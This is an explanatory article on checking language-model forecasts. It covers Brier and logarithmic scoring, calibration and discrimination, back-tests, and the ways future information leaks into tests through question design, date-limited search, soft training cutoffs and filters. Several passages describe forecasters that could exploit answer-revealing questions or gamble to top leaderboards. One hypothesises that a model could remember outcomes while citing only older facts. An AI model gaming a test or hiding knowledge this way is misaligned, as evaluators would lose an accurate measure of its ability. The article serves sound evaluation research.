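# Checking forecasts made by language models: back-tests, live tests, calibration tracking and retraining

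## What makes a forecast checkable

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast how likely a central bank is to raise interest rates next month, or where battery prices are heading. They can produce a probability or a page of analysis within minutes, but checking the forecast takes much longer and is sometimes impossible. Most of the tools for checking forecasts are older than language models. Meteorologists built many of them in the twentieth century to judge rain forecasts, and statisticians worked out the theory. In research on language model forecasting, "forecaster" usually means the model together with any search tools it can use and the instructions it is given.

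Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked recent models how likely Disney's live-action remake of *Moana* was to take more than $56.6 million at the box office in its first weekend. The models had to answer as if it were July 1, 2026, before the film came out. They gave probabilities from 72% to 99%, but the film took $43.1 million.

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a model gives an event a 72% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, because outcomes with a 28% chance happen often. A miss at 99% looks worse, but about one in a hundred such forecasts should miss even when the probabilities are correct.

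People can judge a set of forecasts, rather than a single one. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about 70 should happen, though the count will usually vary between 61 and 79 by chance. With only ten events, five happening would not be surprising. The events must be unrelated because dozens of forecasts about one film amount to a single trial. Many models answered the *Moana* question, and those that searched for evidence found the same industry consensus, well above the threshold. In the research logs that Wang and colleagues examined, the models that also found gloomier forecasts treated them as tail risk.

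### Four ways the truth can be missing

To score a set of forecasts, a tester needs to know the outcome of each question and be sure the forecaster did not know it when making the forecast. This can go wrong in four ways.

Often the event has not happened yet, so the forecast needs a live test. Testers ask the model the question now, store its forecast, and score it when the question resolves, meaning when someone settles it as Yes, No or a value under a rule fixed in advance. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, and add that it can take months or years.

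If the event has already happened, a tester can run a back-test, which scores the model at once on past questions with known outcomes. Each question has an as-of date, and the forecaster may use only information published before then. An event that is over can still be forecast if its result was unpublished on that date. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. On the as-of date, July 1, the quarter was over, but the statistics office would not release its figure until August 13. Because the model may have read about the outcome in training, the tester also needs its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs as guidance and do not guarantee them. If information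 from after the as-of date reaches the model by any route, which researchers call temporal leakage, the score partly measures memory.

A conditional forecast can't be checked against an outcome if its condition is never met. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance that inflation would pass some level by December if the Bank of Korea held its interest rate steady in July 2026. The bank raised the rate, so nobody can observe what inflation would have been under a hold, and the usual scoring method for conditional forecasts records no loss. The forecast can only be checked for consistency, by testing whether the forecaster's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability. For example, the probability that inflation passes the level given a hold and the probability given no hold, each weighted by the chance of that decision, must add up to the forecaster's unconditional probability.

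Finally, the statement may be too vague to settle. "Korean monetary policy will probably tighten over the coming period" has no date and no threshold, and readers attach quite different numbers to "probably". Someone has to rewrite the sentence as a claim with a deadline and a resolution rule before any test can start. The GDP question above is a good example because it specifies the figure, the threshold and the release that will be used to resolve it.

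### Scoring rules

Once the outcomes are known, the most common measure is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of Yes, and y is 1 when the answer is Yes and 0 when it is No, the score for one question is (p − y)², and the score for a set is the average. Lower is better. For *Moana*, the 72% forecast scores 0.52 and the 99% forecast scores 0.98. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on any set of questions.

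The name comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing verification schemes tempted forecasters to hedge or play the system, and so forecast something other than what they thought would occur. He wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. His version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2, and halving his scores gives the modern ones. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who can't tell one day from another does best by saying 30% every day, which scores 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on the modern one.

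The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is log p when the event happens and log(1 − p) when it does not. Researchers often flip the sign so that lower is better here too. With the sign flipped and natural logarithms, the two *Moana* forecasts score 1.27 and 4.61. The gap is much wider than with the Brier score, and it has no limit, because a forecaster that gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score.

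Both scores do what Brier wanted, and statisticians have a name for the property. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can never improve its expected score by reporting something other than its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability q, and let it report p. Its expected score is

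q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 70%, 0.25 from forecasting 50%, and 0.30 from forecasting 100%. The same argument applies to the logarithmic score, with a different penalty for the distance between p and q.

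A small change can make a scoring rule improper, so that honest forecasts no longer get the best expected score. Suppose forecasts are scored by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which seems as natural as the squared difference. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely then expects an error of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they say 100%. A forecaster trying to minimize this error would round every probability to 0% or 100%.

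Accuracy counts a forecast as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%. Gneiting and Raftery class this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score, but so do many dishonest ones. A forecaster that believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect to be right 70% of the time whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two models that put 0.55 and 0.95 on the same event, which are identical as yes-or-no predictions. Paleka and colleagues would use accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure, which seems right.

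Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast has the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to top a leaderboard can improve their chances by gambling. Paleka and colleagues show this with a toy contest in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips will lean two to one towards heads or tails. An honest forecaster says 50% on every flip and gets a logarithmic score of −0.69 per flip in either case (higher is better). A gambler who says two-thirds heads every time gets −0.64 if the lean is towards heads and −0.87 if it is towards tails. The gambler's average is worse, about −0.75. But if a second gambler says two-thirds tails every time, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster once the series is long enough. Real questions can also depend on a shared unknown. The result of the 2024 US presidential election affected many questions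 about 2025, so a forecaster that treated one result as certain had a good chance of either leading the table or doing very badly.

Wrong resolutions can also reward a forecaster for reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways, and that an automated system in earlier work got 1% to 5% of its resolutions wrong. In a simple case they analyze, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fixed share η of outcomes is flipped. A forecaster can then slightly improve its expected logarithmic score by never forecasting below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that value, even when it believes the true probability is more extreme. With 5% of outcomes flipped, the floor is about 9%.

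### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score says how large the errors were and nothing about their kind. Two properties matter separately.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts from his bureau. Rain was more common when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasts were informative, but when forecasters gave 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He concluded that they should adjust their scale.

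A common summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of Yes in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Forecasters with similar overall scores can differ a lot in calibration. Wang and colleagues gave models the same 287 questions and the same search tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had Brier scores of roughly 0.17 and 0.18, but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. The Claude model's stated probabilities were therefore off by about 11 percentage points on average, which matters to anyone weighing a probability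 against the consequences of acting on it.

Discrimination is the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster discriminates well if events it rates as likely happen much more often than events it rates as unlikely, whatever exact probabilities it assigns. Meteorologists call this property "resolution", a word that in forecasting also means determining a question's outcome.

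In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. In the terms that *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses for them,

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, put all forecasts with the same stated probability p_k into a group k. Let n_k be the size of the group, f_k the share of its events that happened, and f the share that happened overall, known as the base rate. Then

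- miscalibration = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − p_k)²
- discrimination = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It is the score of a forecaster that gives the base rate every time, and it is largest when half the answers are Yes. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the other two terms, miscalibration and discrimination, in an easier way. Each stated probability is replaced with how often the answer was Yes when that probability was given. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the new forecasts score than the constant base rate.

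Suppose 100 questions resolve, 30 of them Yes. A forecaster said 10% on 60 of the questions, and 6 of those events happened. It said 60% on the other 40, and 24 of those happened. In both groups, events happened exactly as often as forecast, so miscalibration is 0. Discrimination is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. A forecaster who always said 30% would score 0.21.

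Now let another forecaster sort the questions into the same two groups but say 0% and 100%.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on 60 questions, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 0% on the same 60, 100% on the same 40 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 30% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 70% |

The overconfident forecaster separates likely from unlikely events exactly as well as the careful one and has the same accuracy, but its Brier score is worse than that of someone who never read the questions. Correcting its probabilities would fix this. No such correction can help the forecaster that always says 30%, because it gives every event the same probability.

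Real models are closer to the bottom row than one might like. Li and colleagues gave several models questions from Polymarket without search tools or context. For Claude Opus, on questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, mostly after its training data ended, the split was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The model was well calibrated, but it separated the questions only a little more than half as well as the imaginary forecaster in the first row. These were older Claude models working from memory, so the figures don't show what current systems with search can do.

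In the same study, discrimination was higher, at 0.048, on questions that resolved before 2025, as expected, since the model could have seen them in training. Yet the overall Brier score was worse, at 0.207, because those questions had a higher uncertainty term and the model was less well calibrated on them. Someone comparing only the overall Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the model had separated events better on the newer questions.

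Murphy's formula assumes that the forecaster uses a limited number of distinct probabilities. Many models give 0.37 on one question and 0.41 on the next, so testers have to group forecasts into bins. Siegert points out that the formula's three parts then no longer add up exactly to the score. The choice of bins also affects the results. If every forecast gets its own bin, the share of Yes outcomes in each bin is either 0 or 1, so any forecaster seems to discriminate perfectly.

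### A calibrated forecast that is nearly useless

Calibration alone is a poor guide to how good a forecaster is, though it is the property people most often ask about. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. For each cardinal, a forecaster is asked "Will Cardinal X become pope?" and answers 1%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 is elected, but the forecasts give no information about which one it will be.

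A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners for pope and 0.5% to each of the other 95 candidates, and one of the five wins. In the 10% group, 20% of the candidates won, and in the 0.5% group none did, so this forecaster is measurably miscalibrated. But because only one candidate can win a conclave, the share of winners among the five front-runners had to be either 20% or zero, and could not have matched the 10% forecast. Over many conclaves, these probabilities might turn out to be very good.

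Proper scores rank the informed forecaster above the one that always gives 1%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other, because the informed forecaster's discrimination more than makes up for its miscalibration. The logarithmic score, with its sign flipped so that lower is also better, separates them more clearly, at 0.032 against 0.056.

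Predicting rare events well improves the Brier score only slightly, which is a problem when a test mixes rare events with toss-ups. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 5% and 50 with a base rate of 50%. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives the base rate on the toss-ups averages about 0.125. Another gives the base rate on the rare events but improves its score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, averaging about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster wins easily, even if the rare events were the ones that mattered. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

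Comparing forecasters only on identical questions also helps. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, subtracts the agent's Brier score from that of the market price on the same question. In its example, the market stood at 60%, the agent said 80%, and the event happened, which gives 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in the agent's favour. In the average over many questions, the Brier score's uncertainty term is the same for the agent and the market, so it cancels and leaves only their differences in discrimination and calibration.

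## Back-tests on past questions and how the future leaks into them

Developers of forecasting systems try many prompts, models and search tools, and they want to know within hours whether each change helped. A back-test can be done in an afternoon, while a live test takes weeks or months. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) ran a forecaster called BLF five times on each of 400 past questions. A run of that size takes one to three hours and costs about $250.

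In a back-test, the tester picks a past date, gathers questions that were open then and have since resolved, has the forecaster answer them using only information from before that date, and scores the answers.

Traders have long back-tested simple rules, but *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, explains why language models are harder to back-test. A rule such as "buy companies that cost less than ten times their yearly earnings" uses only the numbers the tester supplies, so it can run on prices from 2015 as if it were 2015. A language model, like a human trader, can't forget what it has learned about events after 2015. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) found that none of the models tested followed such an instruction when forecasting economic figures.

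The as-of date therefore has to come after the model's training cutoff. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's training data ends in July 2025, so FutureSearch can test it on New York's mayoral election of November 2025. Testing on events from a year or more ago would usually require an older, weaker model. Paleka and colleagues note that the usable period is getting shorter, because training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and developers replace their models sooner. A shorter period leaves fewer questions, all of them about the near future. If developers start updating models continuously, back-tests may become impossible.

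Paleka and colleagues found that even when the as-of date is late enough, information about the outcome can reach the forecaster through the choice of questions, the search engine and the model.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include this question in a back-test, since she died in 2022 and the answer is No. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so No was the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025. A forecaster given the date of the test can work out the answer without any information about her health.

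The same thing happens with any question that has a distant deadline and can resolve early in only one direction. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues published a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Because that question had resolved by January 2024, the answer has to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset are like this. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

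These shares limit how much the flaw can improve a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions without exploiting the flaw, but instead gets them all exactly right. Its overall score improves by about 0.008 if they make up 3.8% of the test, and by 0.02 if they make up 10%. An improvement of 0.02 is enough to move a model from third place to first in some recent comparisons. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster could have exploited the flaw, but they have no proof that any did.

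Testers can avoid this by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The Sudan question would have to wait until 2036. This rule leaves fewer questions, and good ones are already scarce. On Manifold, a platform where people bet play money, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, and many were personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?" The rule also removes long-range questions first, so a back-test that follows it gives little evidence of how well a model forecasts events years away.

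### Questions written after the event

Some developers have dealt with the shortage by having language models write questions from news articles, which also report the answers. Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Hui Dai and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. One of its questions is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October. The question exists because someone found a body there, so the answer is Yes.

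News articles mostly report things that happened, and rarely mention that something unlikely didn't happen. Questions based on them therefore lean towards Yes, and the more specific the question, the more strongly it hints that the answer is Yes. Some reasonable questions also never get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so no article prompts a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

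To measure how well wording alone predicts the answers to Daily Oracle's questions, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa to answer them. DeBERTa is a small language model from 2021 that predates the events and had no access to news. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time, and they tested the model only on questions from a later period than its training questions. It got over 80% right. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, it got up to 80%. The same method reached only 55% on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 59% on Manifold, where people wrote the questions before the events. A model this weak was almost certainly relying on the wording of Daily Oracle's questions rather than forecasting.

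Writing better questions helps, but not enough. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the Daily Oracle procedure with a newer model and improved instructions, DeBERTa still answered 55% of the four-option questions correctly. Another approach adds a slightly altered copy of each question, worded so that its answer is the opposite. This makes Yes and No answers equally common, but the questions are still oddly specific.

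Wang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in FABench, the benchmark that includes the *Moana* question. For regular events such as earnings reports and central bank decisions, a language model picks releases from calendars published before the as-of date. A template turns each release into a question, and a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier values, so the outcome can't influence the wording. One-off events are harder, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge writing some questions in the first release with the outcomes visible. They also describe a subtler case in another benchmark, Hindcast, which tests forecasters on old Polymarket questions using an archive of Reddit posts. Its developers kept only questions where the posts strongly supported the side that later won. Although the posts all predate the as-of date, this selection removed the cases in which Reddit was wrong.

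### Search engines with a date limit

A forecaster needs to read the news, so many back-tests let it use an ordinary search engine with a date limit. Google, for example, can limit results to pages from before a given day. The results can still contain later information, because web pages change and the search runs on today's version of the engine.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was a genuinely old article on how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to January 6 only if one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. For comparison, a search for "June 18" returned no mention of the Battle of Waterloo,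 which took place on that day in 1815.

A search engine may rank an old article highly because of later events. Even if the article contains no later facts, its ranking shows the forecaster which of thousands of old articles turned out to matter. No one can detect this by reading the article, so filters don't help. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword search or older search models, though both would find less.

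Paleka and colleagues gave only examples of leaks, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often pages leak. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each, and fetched about 100 pages per question from Google, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo. Another language model then rated each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the limit) to 4 (directly gives the answer). About a third of the pages contained some later information. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained a major clue. The model's ratings exactly matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by one point.

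The leaks had four main causes:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a database first published in 2017 that included launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other articles.** An article from 2016 contained nothing new itself, but a "related articles" box mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
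- **Missing events.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Pages had more time to change when the date limit was further back. The share containing later information was about 46% on Google for limits in 2021 and 2022, and 27% for limits in 2025. But even a date limit only weeks old can let later information through. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded what four search services returned in September 2026 while 150 prediction-market questions were still open. After the questions settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them, using each service's date filter where it had a suitable one. The new results often revealed the outcome, mostly through final scores, earnings releases and lists of product changes.

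| Search service with date limit | Questions whose answer the results gave away | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 41% | El Lahib and colleagues |
| DuckDuckGo | 55% | El Lahib and colleagues |
| Serper (returns Google results) | 43% | Tao and colleagues |
| Tavily | 60% | Tao and colleagues |
| Exa | 92% | Tao and colleagues |

The two studies used different numbers of searches and different raters, so small differences in the table mean little. Tao and colleagues' rater also flagged 10% of questions using search results recorded before the questions settled, mostly because of false alarms or facts that were already public, but rating errors can't explain a gap as large as that between 10% and 92%. Exa's filter removed every page it dated after the limit but let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results. Rejecting all undated pages would also remove most of the useful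 evidence, because only 36.8% of the documents in ForecastGym carry a date.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower estimate of leakage, 1.65% of search responses. The paper's system, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, has several agents search the news separately and a supervisor agent resolve their disagreements. In back-tests on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, it did about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. To find out whether leaks explained this, Alur and colleagues had a language model check 4,411 search responses, and it flagged 236. A manual check of 502 responses suggested that about four in five flags were false alarms, but also that the model missed some leaks. Leaving out the flagged responses barely changed the score.

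Alur and colleagues' estimate of 1.65% is lower than El Lahib and colleagues' figure of a third partly because Alur and colleagues looked for signs that the forecaster knew the outcome, while El Lahib and colleagues counted pages with any later information. Alur and colleagues also blocked web pages that often leaked. But 1.65% is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the manual sample but only 5% of the full set, so the checking model appeared to miss a smaller share of leaks than it did. In the sample, 9 of the 421 unflagged responses leaked. If that rate holds for all unflagged responses, about 3% of all responses leaked.

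The leak rate also depends on the model doing the searching. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored better than any other model Alur and colleagues tried in their system, but they dismissed the result as illusory after finding that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. The live parts of web pages were a common source of leaks in their back-tests. For example, a search about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, limited to July 21, 2024, returned the price from July 2025 because the page displayed current prices.

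### Training cutoffs that are softer than stated

Even without search tools, a model can have learned the outcome in training, because its stated cutoff date is only a guide. That date may refer only to the main stage of training, while examples of good and bad answers that the developer collected later contain small amounts of newer information.

Paleka and colleagues give an example using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked the model when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it answered that it had no record of such a meeting. When they first told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. The meeting was only announced on November 8, after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues add that this doesn't prove a leak, because the press was already discussing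 a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

The instructions a company adds to its chatbot can also reveal later events to the model. Anthropic's chatbot was reportedly told in its instructions that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, though the model's own knowledge ended in November 2024. Testers can avoid this by using the model outside the company's chatbot.

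The safest choice is an as-of date after the model's release, since a model whose weights no longer change can't have learned anything later. This rules out months of otherwise usable questions and may leave none for a new model. As a compromise, Paleka and colleagues suggest an as-of date a few months after the stated cutoff, but as cutoffs move closer to release dates, the two rules give nearly the same date.

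A tester can also look for signs of memory by asking the questions without search. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after all their questions had settled. It scored 0.266, slightly worse than always saying 50%. In FABench, where most models came out after the as-of date, the best model without search scored about 0.20. Neither result suggests that the models knew the answers. But a model could have remembered a handful of outcomes without this being visible in its average score, and a good score without search may come from good judgment rather than memory.

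### Saving the documents in advance

A tester can save documents while the questions are still open and let forecasters search only that fixed collection, called a frozen corpus, instead of relying on a search engine to reconstruct the past. The tester knows each document is old enough from when it was saved, so the date printed on the page doesn't matter.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes Bench to the Future 2, which uses this method. FutureSearch, where they work, wrote questions in October 2025 that resolved by the end of the year, and saved an average of 10,100 web pages for each one. The researchers removed any with ambiguous rules, doubtful resolutions or answers that people could already have known in October. This left 1,417 questions on government policy, markets, diplomacy, court cases and other topics. An earlier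 version from 2025 had only 299 questions, many of them easy or related to each other.

The models search and read the saved pages much as they would use the web, but they have no internet access. With a simple instruction to research the question and give a probability, they got these Brier scores:

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
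| Grok 4.20 Beta (1,300 questions) | 0.165 |

Because the documents stay the same, the researchers could also test why one model did better than another. They gave all the models the same research summaries and took away their search tools. Claude's score worsened to 0.153, while Gemini's stayed about the same at 0.141. Claude's lead therefore came from finding better evidence, not from judging the same evidence better. A live test can't easily show this because the web changes between runs.

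FutureSearch's own forecasting system did best, scoring 0.119 on the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed. The company developed it using this benchmark, so part of its lead may come from tuning to these questions.

A frozen corpus takes planning, since nobody can go back and save the pages later. It also becomes unusable for newer models whose training data includes the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, because it showed knowledge of the outcomes. Search rankings can also leak the future, even when the documents themselves don't. Bench to the Future 2 uses today's Google to rank results and then drops the pages it hasn't saved, so articles that became important later can still rank high.

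ForecastGym avoids the ranking problem by saving the search results exactly as each service returned them. But the forecaster can't run its own searches, so its score depends heavily on what someone else searched for. About four in five web addresses in ForecastGym came from only one of the four services. When Gemini 3.8 Flash read the results, its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the service. Scores varied less, from 0.217 to 0.244, among the four models that Tao and colleagues compared on results from a single service.

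Wang and colleagues built FABench's archive from existing collections, so they didn't need to know the questions in advance. It contains about 20 million news pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had captured before July 1, 2026, and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. The search ranks pages using only the words in the archive, which keeps later knowledge out of the ranking too. They can make a new test for any past date the news collection covers, and so keep up with new models. The archive is weakest on technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on company or regulator websites rather than in the news.

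### Screening pages and claims

To fill these gaps, FABench also lets forecasters search the live web, but a language model checks each page before the forecaster sees it. The checker first removes extra material such as lists of recommended articles. It then checks whether the rest was public before the as-of date, and withholds the whole page if it wasn't or if the timing is unclear. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

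The checker is given neither the question nor the answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, another system from 2026, whose filter receives both. That filter once removed a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast turned out to be right. Removing correct predictions makes the test unfairly hard, and giving the filter the answer could also make the test too easy.

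The forecasters' scores suggest that FABench's checker works well. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score was about 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive, 0.174 with the screened web and 0.173 with both. If many leaks got through, the models should have scored much better with the screened web than with the archive, which contains nothing from after the as-of date. All eight models did only slightly better with the screened web, which also offers a larger amount of legitimate evidence.

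Murphy's BLF uses four layers of protection:

1. The search engine, Brave, limits results by date.
2. A language model reads each result and removes those that contain later information.
3. Tools that fetch data such as share prices stop at the as-of date.
4. The system blocks web addresses named in the question or its resolution rule, since those pages may show the outcome.

Murphy then had a different language model check 2,272 search results. By that model's labels, the filter had caught 320 of 341 leaks, and 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster contained leaks. But because a forecaster reads many results for each question, at least one leak got through on 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The filter also removed 577 results that the second model labeled clean, or 30% of all clean results. One was a page about the usual weather in Dijon, which the filter rejected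 because it mentioned June 2025. No person checked the labels, and the second model made mistakes.

Even a filter that removes every page containing the result can distort a test. Suppose a sports website publishes a preview saying the favourite will win, then adds a report of the surprise defeat to the same page. The filter removes the whole page, including the preview, which a forecaster at the time would have read and perhaps believed. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing misleading evidence in this way makes forecasters look better than they are.

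Date limits on data tools have a similar weakness, because organizations revise old figures. In 2002, Enron drastically changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show what it originally reported. A tool limited to data up to 2000 would still return the revised figures, which nobody had in 2000. A clean test needs the version of the data that was public on the as-of date.

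None of these filters can remove what the model remembers from training. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to catch this remembered information by checking the reasons the model gives for its forecast. In their system, TimeSPEC, the model first searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with an explanation. A supervisor then splits the explanation into individual claims and searches for the date when each became public. If any became public after the as-of date, the supervisor discards them. The model then searches again and writes a new explanation, which the supervisor also checks. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

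Zhang and colleagues also wanted to measure how much leaked claims matter, since a leaked detail may have no effect on the forecast. They give each claim a weight called a Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It is the average change in the prediction's score when the claim is added to the explanation, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. If φ_i is the weight of claim i, and ℓ_i is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other, then

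leakage rate = Σ |φ_i| × ℓ_i / Σ |φ_i|.

If an explanation has three claims with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is leaked, the leakage rate is 50%. Twenty claims can be combined in over a million ways, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights from a sample of those combinations.

The TimeSPEC test used three models and 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' training cutoffs, so the training data could have included the outcomes. The table compares a date-limited search alone with the full TimeSPEC system.

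| Model | Leakage, search alone | Leakage, TimeSPEC | Brier score, search alone | Brier score, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

On 827 newer questions, which the models couldn't have known about from training, the leakage rate with search alone was between 17% and 19%. All of that leakage must have come from the search results, which is further evidence against relying on date limits. TimeSPEC reduced the rate to between 3% and 4%.

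The low leakage rates on the old questions are less convincing. TimeSPEC's supervisor and the leakage measure find and date claims in much the same way, so both may miss the same leaks. More importantly, a model that remembers an outcome can leave it unmentioned and cite only old, legitimate facts that point to the right answer, and every claim will pass. With no search and only an instruction to respect the date, Kimi scored 0.132 on these questions, with a measured leakage rate of 2.7%. That score is far better than those of models without search in FABench or ForecastGym. The questions may be easier, but the model may also have remembered outcomes without saying so. Murphy makes the same point about BLF, that finding no future facts in a model's reasoning doesn't show that it had no knowledge of them.

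### Models that have only read old text

The most thorough solution to the memory problem is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Researchers can then test it on questions from any later year. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text that Common Crawl had collected by the model's cutoff date. Because a page can't be collected before it is written, this method may leave out some text written before the cutoff, but it doesn't let in text written afterward.

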